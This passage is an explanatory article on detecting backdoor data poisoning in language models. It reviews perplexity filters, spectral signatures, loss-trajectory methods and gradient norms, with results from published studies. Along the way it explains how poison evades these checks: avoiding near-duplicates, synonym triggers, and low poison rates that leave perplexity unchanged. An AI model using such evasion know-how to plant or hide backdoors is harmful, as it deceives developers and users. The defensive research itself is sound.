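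The filter stopped working. In the one setting with a reported result, discarding the 2% of files with the lowest perplexity caught only 1% of the poison, which is less than discarding a random 2% would catch. Catching 80% of the poison required discarding about 72% of the data.

The same thing happened to spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Madry proposed in 2018. It uses the model's internal activity instead of its predictions. The defender trains a model on all the data, runs each file through it, and averages the last hidden layer's output over the tokens, which gives one list of numbers per file. After subtracting the average over all files, the defender finds the direction in which the files differ most. Files far out along this direction get a high score, and the defender discards them, hoping that the backdoor has made the poisoned files stand out.

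| How the poison was made | Low perplexity: recall at 2% removed | Low perplexity: removal for 80% recall | Spectral signatures: recall at 2% removed | Spectral signatures: removal for 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 copies of each file | 47–60% | 2.8–5.7% | 56–66% | 2.5–3.2% |
| 70 copies of each file | 19% | 52% | 31% | 67% |
| Almost no near-duplicates | 1% | 72% | 1.6% | 86% |

The middle row comes from a different attack, which also put more random tokens into each copy, so the rows differ in more than the number of copies. Still, both methods get worse as the copies become fewer or less alike, even though one uses predictions and the other uses hidden activity.

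Rubel and colleagues conclude that both methods were mainly finding near-duplicates, not the files that created the backdoor. They give two further reasons for spectral signatures: copies without the trigger and payload scored much the same as copies with them, and some genuine files that happened to contain the trigger scored very low. They caution that they examined only the last hidden layer and that another layer might do better.

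In their test without near-duplicates, pasting a function into an unrelated file produces an odd combination, as they point out. That may make the file harder to predict and so move the poison away from the low end of the ranking, whether or not the model has learned the backdoor. Some of the collapse in the perplexity filter's performance could therefore come from the pasting.

A simple calculation still supports their interpretation. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens, ten of which belong to the trigger and payload, and that ordinary code has a perplexity of 16. If the model memorises only those ten tokens, the file's perplexity falls from 16 to 15.6, too small a drop for any filter to detect. If the model has also seen the rest of the file 210 times and gives each of those tokens a probability of 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2. So in a long file, almost all of the drop in perplexity has to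 come from repetition of the surrounding code.

A defender can search for near-duplicates directly, without first training a model on poisoned data. Rubel and colleagues say this search would counter the original version of their attack. The poisoned model's perplexity was therefore most useful against poison that a simpler check would also have found.

#### Short answers may be different

The same arithmetic favours the filter more when texts are short. In the begonia example, the payload makes up 30% of the answer, so memorising it more than halves the perplexity even if every question is different. The results on long code files therefore don't rule out a useful signal in question-and-answer data.

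There is some evidence that repeated payloads make poisoned data detectable. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) compares answers by their words, giving more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the data. The poisoned answers cluster together, while the clean ones are scattered. This method doesn't use perplexity, but it also relies on the fact that an attacker who wants one specific output has to repeat it across the poisoned examples. According to the paper, a poison rate as low as 1% can make the two groups harder to separate, and it proposes filtering out some of the clean examples before clustering the rest.

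After any method flags a group of suspicious examples, the defender still has to find out whether they are harmful or just repetitive. Training a model on that group alone can't rule out harm, even if the model doesn't acquire a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to plant a backdoor by itself but plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature goes with the new behaviour, and that adding the clean examples makes this clear enough for the model to identify the trigger.

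### Does a model learn the backdoor first?

So far, the defender has scored the data after training. An older idea is to watch the loss during training, on the theory that a model learns poisoned examples sooner than clean ones. Li, Koren and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021). They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with each of nine attacks. In every case, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data).

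They argue that the attacker can't easily avoid this weakness. A model needs many features to recognise a cat, but the backdoor needs only one rule, linking the trigger to the chosen class. If that rule were hard to learn, the attacker would need far more poisoned examples.

Li and colleagues found that stopping training early and discarding the images with the lowest loss fails as a defense. Although poisoned images have a low loss on average, some have a high loss, and certain attacks need only 50 or 100 images to work. After about 20 epochs, many clean images also have a low loss. When the researchers selected the 1% of images with the lowest loss at that point, 26% of the selected images were poisoned on CIFAR-10, 89% on a set of traffic signs, and 21% on part of ImageNet, a large photo collection. Random selection would have given about 10%.

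Their remedy was to stop the clean images from reaching a low loss. Whenever an image's loss falls below a floor $\gamma$, training reverses direction and pushes it back up. The quantity that training minimises is

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the image. They set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which corresponds to giving the labelled class a probability of about 61%. The clean images hover around the floor, but the model learns the trigger so quickly that many poisoned images drop well below it anyway. With the floor in place, precision rose to 100% on all three datasets. This test used a simple patch as the trigger.

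The 1% of images isolated this way were all poisoned, but they contained only a tenth of the poison. When Li and colleagues discarded them and retrained from scratch, attack success stayed at 100%. They had to discard 20% of the data to reduce it to 11%. Keeping the 1% and training the model to get those images wrong worked much better, because it breaks the link between the trigger and the chosen class. Attack success fell to 3%, with no loss of accuracy.

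### Mixed results on text

*SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested Anti-Backdoor Learning on BERT text classifiers at a poison rate of 20%. It used four datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), OLID (offensive tweets), AG News (news topics) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). Without a defence, attack success was at least 94% in all sixteen combinations of trigger and dataset. The table shows attack success with Anti-Backdoor Learning.

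| Trigger | SST-2 | OLID | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 0.5% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Sentence pattern | 92.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Synonyms | 97.5% | 95.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The defence removed the backdoor almost completely in seven cases and had almost no effect in the other nine. No type of trigger was consistently easy or hard to defend against. The results probably split this way because the outcome depends on the first few examples the method isolates. The model unlearns the backdoor if those examples are poisoned, but something else if they are clean. He and colleagues give this explanation for one further failure, on QNLI at a poison rate of 1%.

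Their own method also begins with the examples that the model learns most confidently. If $p_e$ is the probability that the model gives to an example's label after epoch $e$, the score is the average over $E$ epochs of

$$\frac{1}{1-p_e}.$$

This exaggerates differences between probabilities near 1. A probability of 0.99 contributes 100, while 0.999 contributes 1,000. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, discarding the highest-scoring examples cut attack success to about 4% on SST-2 and 5% on QNLI. With synonym triggers, where the attacker swaps ordinary words for others of similar meaning, attack success remained at 95.6% on SST-2 and 48.8% on QNLI. He et al. suggest that the model takes longer to connect such a trigger with its label.

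They did much better by starting with the top-scoring 1% and adding examples with similar hidden representations. Attack success with synonyms then fell to 29.4% on SST-2 and 15.6% on QNLI. A model trained on clean data also gave the attacker's label to 22.4% and 13.4% of the same inputs, so much of the remaining success wasn't due to the backdoor.

The filtering also protected two much larger models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Attack success with synonyms fell from about 98% to 18% and 17% on SST-2, and from above 99% to about 8% on QNLI. He et al. describe the filter as a step that comes before training and doesn't depend on the final model, so the result mainly shows that cleaner data is safer for a large model too. It doesn't show that a large model's own losses would reveal the poison.

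#### When the backdoor comes second

A pre-trained language model may instead learn the genuine task before the trigger. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) found this order in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, when they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on poisoned text. They therefore proposed limiting training by using fewer epochs, a lower learning rate or fewer adjustable weights. In one test on SST-2 with a word trigger, restricting the adjustable part of the model cut attack success from 97% to 8%, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

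This is more consistent with the image results than it seems. Li and colleagues trained their classifiers from scratch, so the trigger was quicker to learn than recognising cats. RoBERTa has already learned a great deal about language before fine-tuning starts, so it needs little further training to tell a good review from a bad one, whereas the trigger is new. Among the exceptions was a sentence-pattern trigger on AG News. Shortening training did little against it, perhaps because rewriting the news articles to fit the pattern changed them so much that RoBERTa learned the pattern quickly.

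A defender who fine-tunes a language model can't assume that the first examples to reach a low loss are poisoned. Early in training, they may well be the easiest clean examples.

### Following each example through training

In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that poisoned examples have a lower loss and show two cases in which it fails on images. In the first, the trigger works only on pictures from one class, and the attacker adds correctly labelled pictures from other classes that also contain the trigger. The model can no longer rely on the trigger alone, and its loss is often higher on the poison than on clean images. In the second, all the labels are correct, and the poison has a higher loss throughout training.

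Their method, Telltale, looks at how each example's loss moves instead of how low it is. It has four steps:

1. Record the loss of every example after every epoch, and keep only the part after training has levelled off.
2. Compress each of these sequences with a small neural network, to reduce noise.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes a sequence as a sum of faster and slower waves.
4. Group the examples with a clustering algorithm that treats those far from any dense group as outliers, and flag the ones that separate from the clean majority.

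The defender doesn't need clean data or an estimate of the poison rate. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, Telltale had a recall of 99.9% and a false positive rate of 0.17%. When Gao and colleagues left out both the second and third steps, recall fell to 68.5%, and the method flagged 47% of the clean images. On a completely clean version of CIFAR-10, the full method flagged 1.24% of the images.

It also worked in two tests on text. The first used 25,000 film reviews at a poison rate of 3%, with a misspelled word at the end as the trigger. Recall was 99.42% and the false positive rate was 0.17%, which implies a precision of about 95%. The second used 5,500 short questions at a poison rate of 1%, with the word "Do" at the front as the trigger. Recall was 95.44% and the false positive rate was 0.38%, which implies a precision of only about 72% because there were only about 55 poisoned questions.

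These figures are much better than those the perplexity filters achieved on code, but the task was easier. Both models were small classifiers with older designs, and each only had to learn to associate one word with one label. The loss on a label also isn't diluted by hundreds of other tokens.

A more practical obstacle is the number of epochs. Gao and colleagues trained for 50 epochs on the reviews and 100 on the questions, and used only about the last 15 and 25. He and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for three epochs, and Rubel and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen for one. One epoch gives a single loss per example, so there is no sequence to transform. The defender could train a small stand-in model on the same data for many more epochs, since Telltale's scoring model needn't be the one people will use. But a text generator trained for that long might also memorise the clean examples, and it is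 unclear whether their losses would still move differently from the poison's.

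## Does a poisoned model score differently on ordinary text?

Someone who has a finished model but not its training data can compare the model's perplexity on ordinary, trigger-free text with a clean counterpart's. The backdoor might have raised the perplexity if learning it damaged the model, or lowered it if the poisoned examples provided useful extra training.

Neither effect is likely to be large when the backdoor is narrow. Suppose the garden centre's backdoor leaks a little, so that even without "copper teapot" the model gives the begonia sentence a 1% chance at the end of each answer. If answers are 100 tokens long, this lowers the probability of the correct token by 1% at one position in a hundred, and the average loss rises by

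$$-\frac{\log 0.99}{100}\approx 0.0001.$$

A perplexity of 7.39 would be unchanged to two decimal places, even though one clean answer in a hundred would end with "Long live the begonias". A customer would probably notice that phrase long before anyone noticed the change in perplexity.

### Code models with and without a backdoor

The code-completion study *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* compared several poisoned models with one clean baseline for each model size on about 500 MB of clean Python. The poison rate was 2%, except for one small model at 10%.

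| Model size | Clean perplexity | Poisoned perplexity | Attack success of the poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights | 3.52 | 3.52 (all ten) | 1% to 68% |
| 2 billion | 2.87 | 2.87 to 2.88 | 2% to 77% |
| 6 billion | 2.77 | 2.76 to 2.77 | 12% to 73% |

Some attacks on the ten small models worked well and others failed almost completely, but all ten models have the same perplexity to two decimal places. The model trained at the 10% poison rate also has that perplexity.

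One of the poisoned 6-billion-weight models has a lower perplexity than its clean baseline, 2.76 against 2.77. Its attack success was 67%, but a model of the same size with 73% scored 2.77, so the lower perplexity doesn't correspond to a stronger backdoor. Because the scores are rounded, the true gap could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.02. The baseline was also at a slight disadvantage because the researchers added the poison to the clean data instead of replacing any of it, so the clean model saw slightly less code.

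The same team also tested a defence on poisoned 350-million-parameter models. They switched off the 4% of neurons that were least active on clean code, then fine-tuned the models on another 3 GB of clean files. This lowered perplexity from 3.52 to 3.49, a bigger change than any of the poisoning had caused. When they switched off 8% instead, perplexity was 3.52, the same as before the defence. In one case, this treatment had cut attack success from 66% to 8%, so the model had the same perplexity with a working backdoor as with almost none.

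Scores on a set of 164 programming problems were no more helpful for telling poisoned models from clean ones. The small clean model solved 5.5% of the problems at the first attempt, and all ten small poisoned models did slightly worse, at 5.1% to 5.4%. Among the models with 6 billion weights, all four poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one. Rubel and colleagues attribute these differences to the randomness of sampling. Each size had only one clean baseline, so a lucky score for the small one and an unlucky score for the large one could produce both patterns.

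They do suspect that the poisoned models give worse suggestions for code that relies heavily on the functions the attacks targeted. An average over general Python would hide this. If such code makes up 0.1% of the test set and the loss on it rises by 0.5, the overall loss rises by only 0.0005. A defender who guessed which functions an attacker would target could test code that uses them separately, but that requires knowing something about the payload.

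### A model trained from scratch

Fine-tuning changes a model relatively little, so poison might have a clearer effect when it is present from the start of training. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments in the same training run. One experiment planted backdoors using 235 million tokens, about 0.1% of the data. All ten together altered 1.8% of the data.

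The clean and altered models were unusually well matched. Both started from the same random weights, followed the same learning-rate schedule, and saw the same batches in the same order, apart from the altered text. On 200 million tokens of held-out text, the clean model had a loss of 2.6088 (perplexity 13.58) and the altered model had a loss of 2.6100 (perplexity 13.60). The altered model's perplexity was only 0.12% higher, although it had a working backdoor that made it leak its prompt when the trigger was present.

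Even this small rise can't be attributed to the poison alone, because nine other experiments were running at the same time. A defender would also rarely have a clean model so closely matched to the poisoned one. In another test, Bordt and Pawelczyk trained the clean model for ten steps with the data in a different order. This appeared to change the training loss more than adding the experiments did. The test gives only a rough indication of how much clean models vary, because it was very short and reshuffling also changes which text the loss is measured on.

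### Masked diffusion models

The models discussed so far all generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in no fixed order. Because it doesn't assign probabilities one token at a time, researchers calculate an upper bound on its loss by hiding random parts of a text and measuring how well the model restores them. Perplexities calculated this way can be compared with one another, but not with those of left-to-right models.

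In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) poisoned small masked diffusion models with 139 million weights. They mainly studied an attack that alters the training procedure, but they also tested ordinary data poisoning, which is the relevant case here. The table gives two of their settings, both labelled as using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The trigger was a single word. The models wrote the generated text without the trigger, and GPT-2 Large scored it.

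| Setting | Measure | 0.1% poison | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, trigger "scooted" | Attack success | 0% | 0% | 1.56% | 41.79% |
| | Validation perplexity | 5.70 | 5.72 | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| | Perplexity of generated text | 12.92 | 12.61 | 12.68 | 12.50 |
| Trained from scratch, trigger "smirked" | Attack success | 0% | 68.75% | 77.34% | 98.44% |
| | Validation perplexity | 7.14 | 7.23 | 7.19 | 7.13 |

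In both settings, attack success rises steeply while perplexity on held-out text stays flat.

The first setting is harder to compare with a clean model because its results are probably labelled with the wrong dataset. They are listed under OpenWebText, where the clean model's validation perplexity is 6.42, which would put the poisoned models 11% below it. With the other trigger, fine-tuning on OpenWebText gave perplexities of 7.43 to 7.53, while fine-tuning on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, gave 5.70 to 5.72, the same range as the first setting. The clean model scores 5.61 on WikiText-103, so if the first setting's results belong there, the poisoned models score about 2% above the clean one.

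The second setting has the opposite problem, since the poisoned model's perplexity of 7.14 is well above the clean model's 6.42. But a working backdoor can't be the reason, because the attack had a 0% success rate on that poisoned model. The clean model trained for 200,000 steps and the poisoned ones for 75,000, which probably explains most of the gap.

In one apparent exception, Cao and colleagues trained on WikiText-103 from scratch with the trigger "scooted", and validation perplexity rose from 6.57 to 6.84 as the poison rate increased. At a 1% poison rate, perplexity was 6.69 in these main results but between 6.09 and 6.12 in a separate test with the same trigger and dataset. Something other than the poison rate must differ between the two sets of runs, and its effect on perplexity is larger than the rise.

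#### The text the model writes

A defender could also let the suspect model write freely and have another model score the text. In the fine-tuned setting, the poisoned models' text had a perplexity of 12.50 to 12.92, which is 11% to 15% above the clean OpenWebText reference of about 11.25. (Against the WikiText-103 reference of 11.74, the gap is 6% to 10%.) However, perplexity did not rise with attack success. The highest value came from a model on which the attack never worked, and the lowest from the model with the strongest backdoor.

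Perplexity also depends on how the model generates its text. Cao and colleagues varied the number of steps one poisoned model used to fill in the blanks. Its text had a perplexity of 22.25 with 32 steps and 10.71 with 1,024 steps, although the backdoor worked every time in both cases. At 512 steps, the setting used in the main experiments, the perplexity was 11.77, but the main results give 12.65 for what appears to be the same model. That difference is as large as some of the gaps between poisoned and clean models.

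### When poison does raise perplexity

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, found a clear effect in the other direction. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights from scratch on web text, with two kinds of poison. In both, a user's message contained an unusual character repeated ten times. The reply was either random text or a French translation of part of an English document. For each poison rate $\varepsilon$, they compared the poisoned model with a clean one of the same design, trained on the same number of tokens with the same schedule, and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

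$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{poisoned}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{clean}}}-1.$$

The rise $\Delta$ grew with the poison rate $\varepsilon$, roughly as $\Delta\approx C\varepsilon^{a}$. Both $C$ and the exponent $a$ changed with model size and training length, and $a$ was generally not a whole number.

#### Why the exponent matters

The exponent determines how quickly the signal fades as the attacker uses less poison. A simple argument suggests that it should be 2. Take a model with a single weight $w$, measured from its best value for clean text, so that the clean loss is $L_0+\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$. The number $h$ is the curvature, which describes how steeply the loss rises on either side. Suppose the poison pulls the weight away with a constant force $g$. Training on the mixture then minimises

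$$(1-\varepsilon)\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2-\varepsilon g w,$$

and for small $\varepsilon$ the weight settles at about $w=\varepsilon g/h$. Putting this back into the clean loss gives a rise of

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2g^2}{2h}.$$

The clean loss is almost flat near its minimum, so a small change in the weights raises it very little. With a tenth of the poison, the rise is a hundredth as large. Halder and colleagues prove the same result for any number of weights, as long as the losses are smooth and the clean model is at a proper minimum.

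Their language models didn't follow this rule, so they looked for a simple system that also breaks it and that they could solve exactly. They chose a form of linear regression in which a few clean examples have very large values. The chance that a value exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so a smaller $q$ makes very large values more common. The method caps each example's contribution at $\tau$, and the poisoned examples contribute as much as the cap allows.

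A low cap discards useful information from the largest clean examples, which causes an error proportional to $\tau^{-(q-1)}$. A high cap gives the poison more influence, which causes an error proportional to $\varepsilon\tau$. The best cap balances the two, at around $\tau=\varepsilon^{-1/q}$, where both errors are of order $\varepsilon^{1-1/q}$. The loss depends on the square of the error, so it rises as

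$$\varepsilon^{2-2/q}.$$

For $q=2$, the exponent is 1, and the damage is simply proportional to the poison rate.

That calculation assumes many clean examples for each feature the model has to learn. If there are only a few per feature, they can't dilute the effect of a poisoned example for the same feature. A share of features proportional to $\varepsilon$ then each have a squared error of order $\tau^2$, and the exponent becomes $q/(q+2)$, which is 1/2 for $q=2$. Simulations of the regression matched both formulas.

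Halder and colleagues suggest that training time acts as the cap in a language model. Some combinations of weights have so little curvature that training adjusts them very slowly, and longer training reaches more of them. The model then learns more of the remaining signal in the clean data, but this also lets the poison influence the model more. They found signs of the required spread of curvatures in one of their models. They acknowledge that the connection still rests on assumptions and that the behaviour at very low poison rates needs more experiments.

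For a defender, the differences between these exponents are enormous. Suppose 10% poison raises perplexity by 10%. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the rise would be

- 0.001% if the exponent is 2;
- 0.1% if it is 1;
- 1% if it is 1/2.

Only the last would be easy to see. Bordt and Pawelczyk measured a 0.12% difference with a similar share of backdoor poison and nine other experiments. Their result makes such a slow decline look unlikely, although they used a different poison and training set.

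#### Bulk noise and narrow backdoors

Halder and colleagues, who saw a rise, point to their higher poison rates as the difference from other studies. They used more poison than backdoor researchers usually do because they wanted to study general damage. Their poison was also noise, while the other studies planted proper backdoors, but this doesn't explain the rise by itself. The noise had a fixed trigger too, and a model that learned the poison perfectly would make the same predictions on clean text as before.

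Apart from the theory, the amount of poison matters because their poisoned and clean models trained on the same total number of tokens, so each token of poison replaced a token of clean text. If a fifth of the tokens were poison, the model would have trained on a fifth less ordinary English, and its perplexity on English should be somewhat higher even if the poison did no other harm. In the code study, the poison was added to the clean data, so it didn't replace any clean text.

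The content of the poison probably matters as well. Once a model has learned that "Long live the begonias" follows "copper teapot", its loss on the payload is close to zero, and further copies hardly change the weights. If the payload is random text, the loss stays high, because the model can learn that nonsense follows the trigger but cannot predict which nonsense. Each new example therefore still pushes the weights in some arbitrary direction. A model can learn to produce French, but this takes much more training than learning one sentence, and a model with limited capacity may get worse at English as a result.

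A developer could take higher perplexity as a sign that a large part of the training data is bad. But perplexity is a poor test for a backdoor, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden has no reason to poison that much of the data. Low-quality data, a shorter training run or a badly chosen learning rate could also raise perplexity just as much.

### When the poisoned model scores lower

When a model has lower perplexity than a clean counterpart, most of the possible explanations are harmless. The result may still seem more suspicious than higher perplexity, because damage doesn't usually improve a model.

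The simplest is extra training. If the attacker's examples are added to the clean data, the poisoned model takes more training steps than its clean counterpart. Those extra steps can also be useful, because poison often consists largely of good examples from the right domain. The poisoned files in the code study were mostly ordinary Python, and the researchers left about one in seven of them unchanged. The prankster's 200 answers give sound advice on slugs before they get to the begonias, so a model trained on them may answer gardening questions slightly better.

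Chance can also produce a lower score. Two clean models that start from different random weights, or are trained on the data in a different order, will not have exactly the same perplexity. To know whether a gap of 0.01 is larger than chance would produce, a defender would have to train several clean models and measure how much their perplexities differ. An outsider who struggles to find even one comparable clean model is unlikely to have enough of them for this test.

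The explanation that would point to a backdoor is poison in the test text. Developers often set aside part of a dataset for testing, and if they do so before anyone has found the poison, some of it ends up in the test set. Suppose the average loss on a test set is 2.0, for a perplexity of 7.39. Now suppose that 2% of the text is poisoned and that the model has learned it so well that its loss there is only 0.2. The average becomes

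$$0.98\times 2.0+0.02\times 0.2=1.964,$$

and the perplexity falls to $e^{1.964}\approx 7.13$. This is a drop of 3.5%, much larger than any reliable difference in the studies above. If only 0.1% of the test text were poisoned, perplexity would fall to 7.38, and the change would be lost among the harmless ones.

Researchers usually avoid this effect by testing only on clean text. Rubel and colleagues did so, and noted that in practice the training and test data come from the same sources. In their view, a clean test set can overstate, but not understate, how much poisoning lowers a model's measured quality. A developer who tests on part of the contaminated data might even conclude that the poisoned model is better.

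If a model's perplexity is unexpectedly low, the developer can check the loss on individual examples. Extra training usually lowers the loss a little on many examples, whereas poison in the test set lowers it drastically on a few, by 1.8 in the example above, and leaves the rest unchanged. The developer can then read those few, some of which may be harmless near-duplicates of genuine training text.

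### Perplexity as a measure of attack success

Some papers report that a backdoor raised perplexity by hundreds of points, which seems to contradict the findings above. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The payload was gibberish made of tokens drawn at random from a large vocabulary. They had each model continue the opening of an ordinary document, once with the trigger added and once without, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations.

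The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down, and in the successful attacks the increase was above 200 by the end of training. The continuations without the trigger act as a control. A small or half-trained model may write poor text anyway, and subtracting its normal perplexity leaves only the effect of the trigger.

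This works because the researchers planted the trigger and can activate the backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can generate only the control text, which a successful backdoor of this kind leaves coherent. The large number measures what the model writes after the trigger, not how well it predicts ordinary text.

It also depends on the payload being gibberish. For a second backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues instead counted how often the language changed. Perplexity would be a poor measure of success for the begonia backdoor, even for the prankster, who knows the trigger. One fluent sentence at the end of a long answer would barely change the average perplexity, and if the poisoned model did the scoring, the sentence would lower it.

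## What does the size of a gradient reveal?

The norm of an example's gradient takes more compute to calculate than its loss but gives a defender limited extra information. It largely rises and falls with the loss, and where the two differ, the cause is often the length or wording of the text rather than poison.

### The gradient of the output layer

The connection is easiest to see in the output layer, the last weight matrix of a language model. At each position $t$ in a text, the earlier layers turn everything before that position into a list of numbers called the hidden state, $h_t$. The output layer $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the hidden state gives the scores $z_t=Wh_t$, which the softmax function turns into the predicted probabilities $p_t$. If the correct token is $y_t$, the loss at this position is

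$$-\log p_t(y_t)=-z_t(y_t)+\log\sum_k e^{z_t(k)}.$$

Raising the score of a wrong token raises the loss at a rate equal to that token's probability. For the correct token, the rate is its probability minus one. Together, these rates form the vector $p_t-e_{y_t}$, where $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 for the correct token and a 0 for every other. This error vector is the predicted distribution minus the correct answer. Each score is a row of $W$ times the hidden state, so the chain rule multiplies each rate by $h_t$. Averaging over the $n$ tokens gives the gradient for the whole example:

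$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(p_t-e_{y_t})\,h_t^{\top}.$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix containing the product of each number in the first list and each number in the second. The gradients of a model's other linear layers have the same form, and *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compress gradients without assembling the full matrix.

The norm of an outer product is the product of the two lengths. For a single token, therefore,

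$$\|G\|=\|p-e_y\|\,\|h\|.$$

The first factor depends on the probability the model gives the correct token. In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", the model gave "all", "the", "your" and "that" probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the next word is "all", the error vector is (−0.56, 0.33, 0.15, 0.08), with a length of 0.67. If it is "that", the length is 1.08.

When the correct token has probability $p$ and a single rival has the rest, the length is $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$:

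| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Length of the error vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

If many rivals share the remaining probability, the length is closer to $1-p$, but it still shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident.

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) proves a related result for models with a single output, such as two-way classifiers. For a broad family of loss functions, an example with a lower loss always has a smaller gradient with respect to that output. The rule has exceptions when there are more than two possible answers. If the correct token has probability 0.5 and a single rival has the rest, the loss is 0.69 and the error vector has length 0.71. If the correct token has probability 0.45 and thousands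 of rivals share the rest equally, the loss rises to 0.80 but the length falls to 0.55.

### What this means for poisoned examples

The table also shows that the error vector's length levels off. Once the correct token's probability is near zero, lowering it further raises the loss but hardly changes the gradient. This makes it harder for a defender to use a clean model's gradients to find odd trigger words. In the earlier dilution example, ordinary tokens had probability 1/32 and trigger tokens 1/32,768. The trigger tokens have three times the loss (10.4 against 3.5), but if one wrong token gets all the remaining probability, their error vectors are only 3% longer (1.41 against 1.37).

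Like perplexity, the gradient norm can be larger for a poisoned answer than for a clean one before training and smaller afterwards. In the earlier example of a 20-token answer with six payload tokens, the probability of each payload token rises from 1/1,024 to almost 1 during training, while that of each ordinary token rises from 1/32 to 1/16. If every hidden state has the same length and the tokens' gradients are at right angles to one another, so their squared lengths add up, the poisoned answer's gradient norm is about 1% larger than a clean answer's before training and 16% smaller afterwards.

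The perplexity of this answer moves in the same direction but by far more, so the gradient norm gives a much weaker signal.

### Where the norm and the loss differ

Text length affects the gradient norm even when the loss per token stays the same. If the gradients of a text's $n$ tokens have equal size and are at right angles to each other, the norm of their average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A 400-token text then has a quarter of the norm of a 25-token text. If the software adds the token losses instead of averaging them, the longer text has four times the norm. A defender who ranks a mixed dataset by gradient norm may therefore be sorting it mainly by length, with shorter texts ranked higher if the software averages the losses and longer texts ranked higher if it adds them.

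Two tokens with the same probabilities can also have different gradient norms because their hidden states differ in length. Many current models limit this effect at the output layer by rescaling the hidden state just before it, but a norm taken over all the weights includes layers where activations may vary more.

Gradients from different tokens can also cancel. Suppose a gardening text contains "roses" in one place and "tulips" in another, after contexts that produce the same hidden state. If the model gives each word a probability of 0.5 both times, the error vectors are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). These sum to zero, although each word has a loss of 0.69. If "roses" appeared both times, the loss would be the same but the gradients would reinforce each other.

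None of these effects is specific to backdoors. They could help a filter by accident, for example if the poisoned answers were all unusually short, but a defender can measure length without computing a gradient.

### Has anyone tested the norm by itself?

A limited search of the literature found no test of whether the norm of the weight gradient alone can identify poisoned training examples in a language model. Zhao and colleagues compute a gradient for every example, but their score divides out the gradient's size and uses only its shape. Their main results don't include a filter based on the norm alone.

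The closest evidence on weight gradients comes from image and speech models. Hammoudeh and Lowd plotted the gradient norms of clean and poisoned training examples for an attack on an image classifier and a backdoor in a speech recogniser. In both cases, the norm poorly predicted whether an example was poisoned. Some clean speech recordings had much larger norms than any of the poisoned ones, so removing the examples with the largest gradients would have discarded clean data first.

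A filter for small gradients might do better on a model that has learned the backdoor, but it would also flag clean examples that the model predicts confidently. A filter for low perplexity has the same problem with repeated but harmless text.

### The gradient norm in a training log

Developers often log one gradient norm for each training step. This is usually the norm of the batch's average gradient, which gives little information about any one example, so poison may not appear in the log as a spike.

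Suppose a batch contains 256 examples and its clean gradients average to a vector of length 0.5. One poisoned example whose gradient has a norm of 5, ten times that length, adds a vector of length 5/256, or about 0.02, to the average. The logged norm rises by 4% if this vector points in the same direction as the clean average, and by less than 0.1% if it is at right angles. Ordinary differences between batches could easily hide either change.

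A higher poison rate doesn't necessarily produce a spike either. At a rate of 2%, a shuffled batch of 256 contains about five poisoned examples. If their gradients each have a norm of 5 and all point the same way, at right angles to the average clean gradient, they raise the logged norm from 0.50 to 0.51. Because almost every batch contains some poison, the whole curve moves up slightly, and the developer has no clean run to compare it with. This small contribution fades as the model learns the backdoor.

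Clipping can also hide large peaks. To keep training stable, developers often set a maximum norm and scale down any batch gradient that exceeds it. Halder and colleagues used a maximum of 1.0 when they trained their poisoned models. At that setting, batch gradients with norms of 8 and 1.1 are both scaled down to 1, so they look the same if the software records the norm after clipping. Recording it before clipping preserves the peak, but corrupted text or a learning rate that is too high can also cause peaks.

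A developer looking for poison would need to store a score for each example. The gradient norm of a batch can at most narrow the search to a few hundred examples, and only if the poisoned examples happened to appear close together in training.

### Why influence estimates need normalised gradients

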